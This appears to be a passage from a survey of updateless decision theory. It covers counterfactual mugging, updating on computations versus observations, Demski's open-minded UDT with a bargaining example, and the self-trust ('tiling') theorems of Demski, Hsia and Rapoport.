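Appel generalises this into a rule that an agent should update on everything that stays the same in the predictor's supposition, and only then choose a policy. The proof uses ordinary probability, so it does not quite cover logical uncertainty. If the rule carries over, the agent needs to know what the predictor, a real program, will compute about it, and does not need to care about impossible worlds for their own sake.

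Martín Soto argues that updatelessness leaves most problems between agents unsolved. An agent gains from information, but it may also gain from committing before it has the information, because others can respond to the commitment. A rule for deciding which information to use has the same problem. If the rule draws on everything the agent knows, the agent loses the advantage of committing early, and if it does not, the agent is still being updateless and may commit to something foolish. Agents with different priors could also race to commit before any of them had thought much, with bad results for all.

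### Updating on computations but not on observations

Some writers propose that the agent update on calculation but not on observation. M drops a history as soon as the agent refutes it, but the weights of worlds stay fixed. The agent then pays in the ordinary mugging and refuses in the mathematical one. Supporters like that this never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly. They accept that it loses money in mathematical muggings, but they expect these to be rare and point out that an agent that foresees one can build a successor that will pay. A comment on Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* similarly proposes that an agent should rely on its prior about physics and learn about logic.

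Soto doubts that the line is sharp enough. A commenter on Slepnev's post had described a safe that holds the answer to an empirical question and opens with a combination that anyone can find by solving a mathematical problem. Someone who has not solved the problem is ignorant of an ordinary fact about the world, but for a mathematical reason. Soto adds that even if all agents agreed on where to draw the line, some might refuse to update on computations in order to exploit those that do. The remedy of building a successor also requires an agent to choose a commitment before it has done the relevant thinking.

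The "agent simulates predictor" problem also counts against the proposal. An agent that simulates its predictor and updates on the result will take both boxes and get $1,000. It would have received more money if it had computed less, but the proposal gives it no reason to do so.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Demski looks for a middle course, starting with a mugging that repeats every week based on a single coin toss. If the coin landed tails, the predictor asks for $100 every week forever. If it landed heads, the agent receives $10,000 each week it would have paid. By the original prior, paying is as good in the hundredth week as in the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers to feel increasingly foolish about paying as the weeks pass, and more so if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

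The problem is not limited to repeated muggings, because an agent that has to learn about its world must start with a broad prior. Demski imagines an agent that gives probability 1/2 to Earth and 1/2 to a world of lizards who reward agents for having a policy of refusing muggings on Earth. With the usual payoffs, the agent refuses on Earth if the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, no matter how many years it has spent on Earth without seeing a lizard. The claim that updateless agents pay in Counterfactual Mugging therefore assumes that no other world in the prior gives them a strong enough reason to refuse.

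Demski defines two properties that would prevent this. Let p₀ be the agent's prior and pₙ the same prior updated on its first n observations.

- **Learning-UDT.** For every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning.** At each time t, the agent chooses its policy by some pₙ, and n grows without limit as t does.

For example, in week 100 an agent might use the prior updated on what it had seen by week 10. If the predictor tosses a new coin each week, the agent pays in week 100, because its prior has not been updated on that week's coin. If everything depends on the coin from week 1, the agent pays at first and later stops. Neither definition specifies how quickly the agent must update, and an agent that updates on everything immediately also satisfies both. Demski wants slower updating but does not specify a rate.

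An imaginary critic in the essay objects that an updateless agent fails to do what is best in its own world only when its prior gives it a good reason, and that an agent which will eventually ignore such reasons will want to modify itself so that it never does. Demski replies that a reason in the prior is good only if the prior is good. Suppose someone has an agent act for her and has narrowed her own prior down to two candidates. She can't tell which one expresses her beliefs, but the agent will be able to. She would want it to find out and use the right one, since a policy that compromises between the two could be disastrous according to her real prior. Demski thinks people are in the same position with regard to themselves, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

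Demski also sketches a version in which the possible worlds bargain with each other. Suppose the agent starts with $500, the predictor will come five times, and the worlds agree to maximise the product of their final amounts:

| Times the agent pays | Heads world | Tails world | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
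| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, but it would pay all five times if it maximised the average. In a single mugging, the agent in the tails world gains nothing by paying, so it has no reason to bargain. Demski therefore has to assume that the muggings are part of some larger agreement, and describes the whole idea as hand-waving.

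### What an updateless agent can trust

The critic says that any departure from updatelessness creates a motive for self-modification. Demski answers that nobody had proved that updateless agents lack such motives. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) supplies proofs under stated assumptions. In that paper, a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent does not want to change it in its later self.

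Their first theorem covers UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has the same expected utility as one that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to self-modify. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT1.1 fixes every decision in a single calculation, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust.

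UDT1 decides one output at a time, so it must trust its other decisions. The second theorem adds the assumption that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of that policy's outputs also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. This coordination assumption excludes games in which two runs can get stuck in the worse of two equilibria. Given both assumptions, UDT1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues criticize their own result on the grounds that the agent trusts itself only because they assumed it believes its decisions are good.

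The third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision rule. It makes five assumptions:

- Each self-modifying action changes the agent's output for exactly one other observation, and cannot force further self-modification.
- Such an action is worth exactly as much as a harmless imitation of it, supposing that the policy already contained the changed output.
- The agent is certain that each of its outputs is the one UDT1 recommends, though it need not know which output that is.
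- The agent is certain that the output UDT1 picks for the other observation is also part of the best pair of outputs.
- The agent expects that, if it leaves the other output to a rule that picks its part of the best pair, it will do at least as well as the best pair.

So UDT1 again does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, and this time the agent does not need to predict its later decisions. Demski and colleagues regard the last assumption as a weakness. It resembles knowing how good one's next chess move will be without knowing the move itself. The proof also needs probabilities about the agent's own probabilities, and none of the computationally feasible frameworks they use here provides them.

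All three theorems take the prior as given. Demski and colleagues say that under logical uncertainty, the "prior" of an agent that is still computing is terrible. They want the agent to act as if it had updated wherever that is advantageous, and they illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the agent is asked for $10 if a coin lands heads and can receive $100 if it lands tails. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor imagines the agent with the same practice tosses, the agent should use them, and pay if it estimates the probability of heads at less than 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. In both cases the agent updates exactly as far as the predictor does, much as Appel recommends.

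To apply this to calculations, we must define what the agent "observes" when it computes. Demski and colleagues propose treating its complete list of beliefs as the observation, so that a policy maps belief states to actions. But a logical inductor gives probabilities to only finitely many sentences at a time, and a sentence describing all its future beliefs would be far longer than any of them. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra conditions that would give such long sentences sensible probabilities. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further conditions, UDT1 could then work under logical uncertainty, but they have not proved this.
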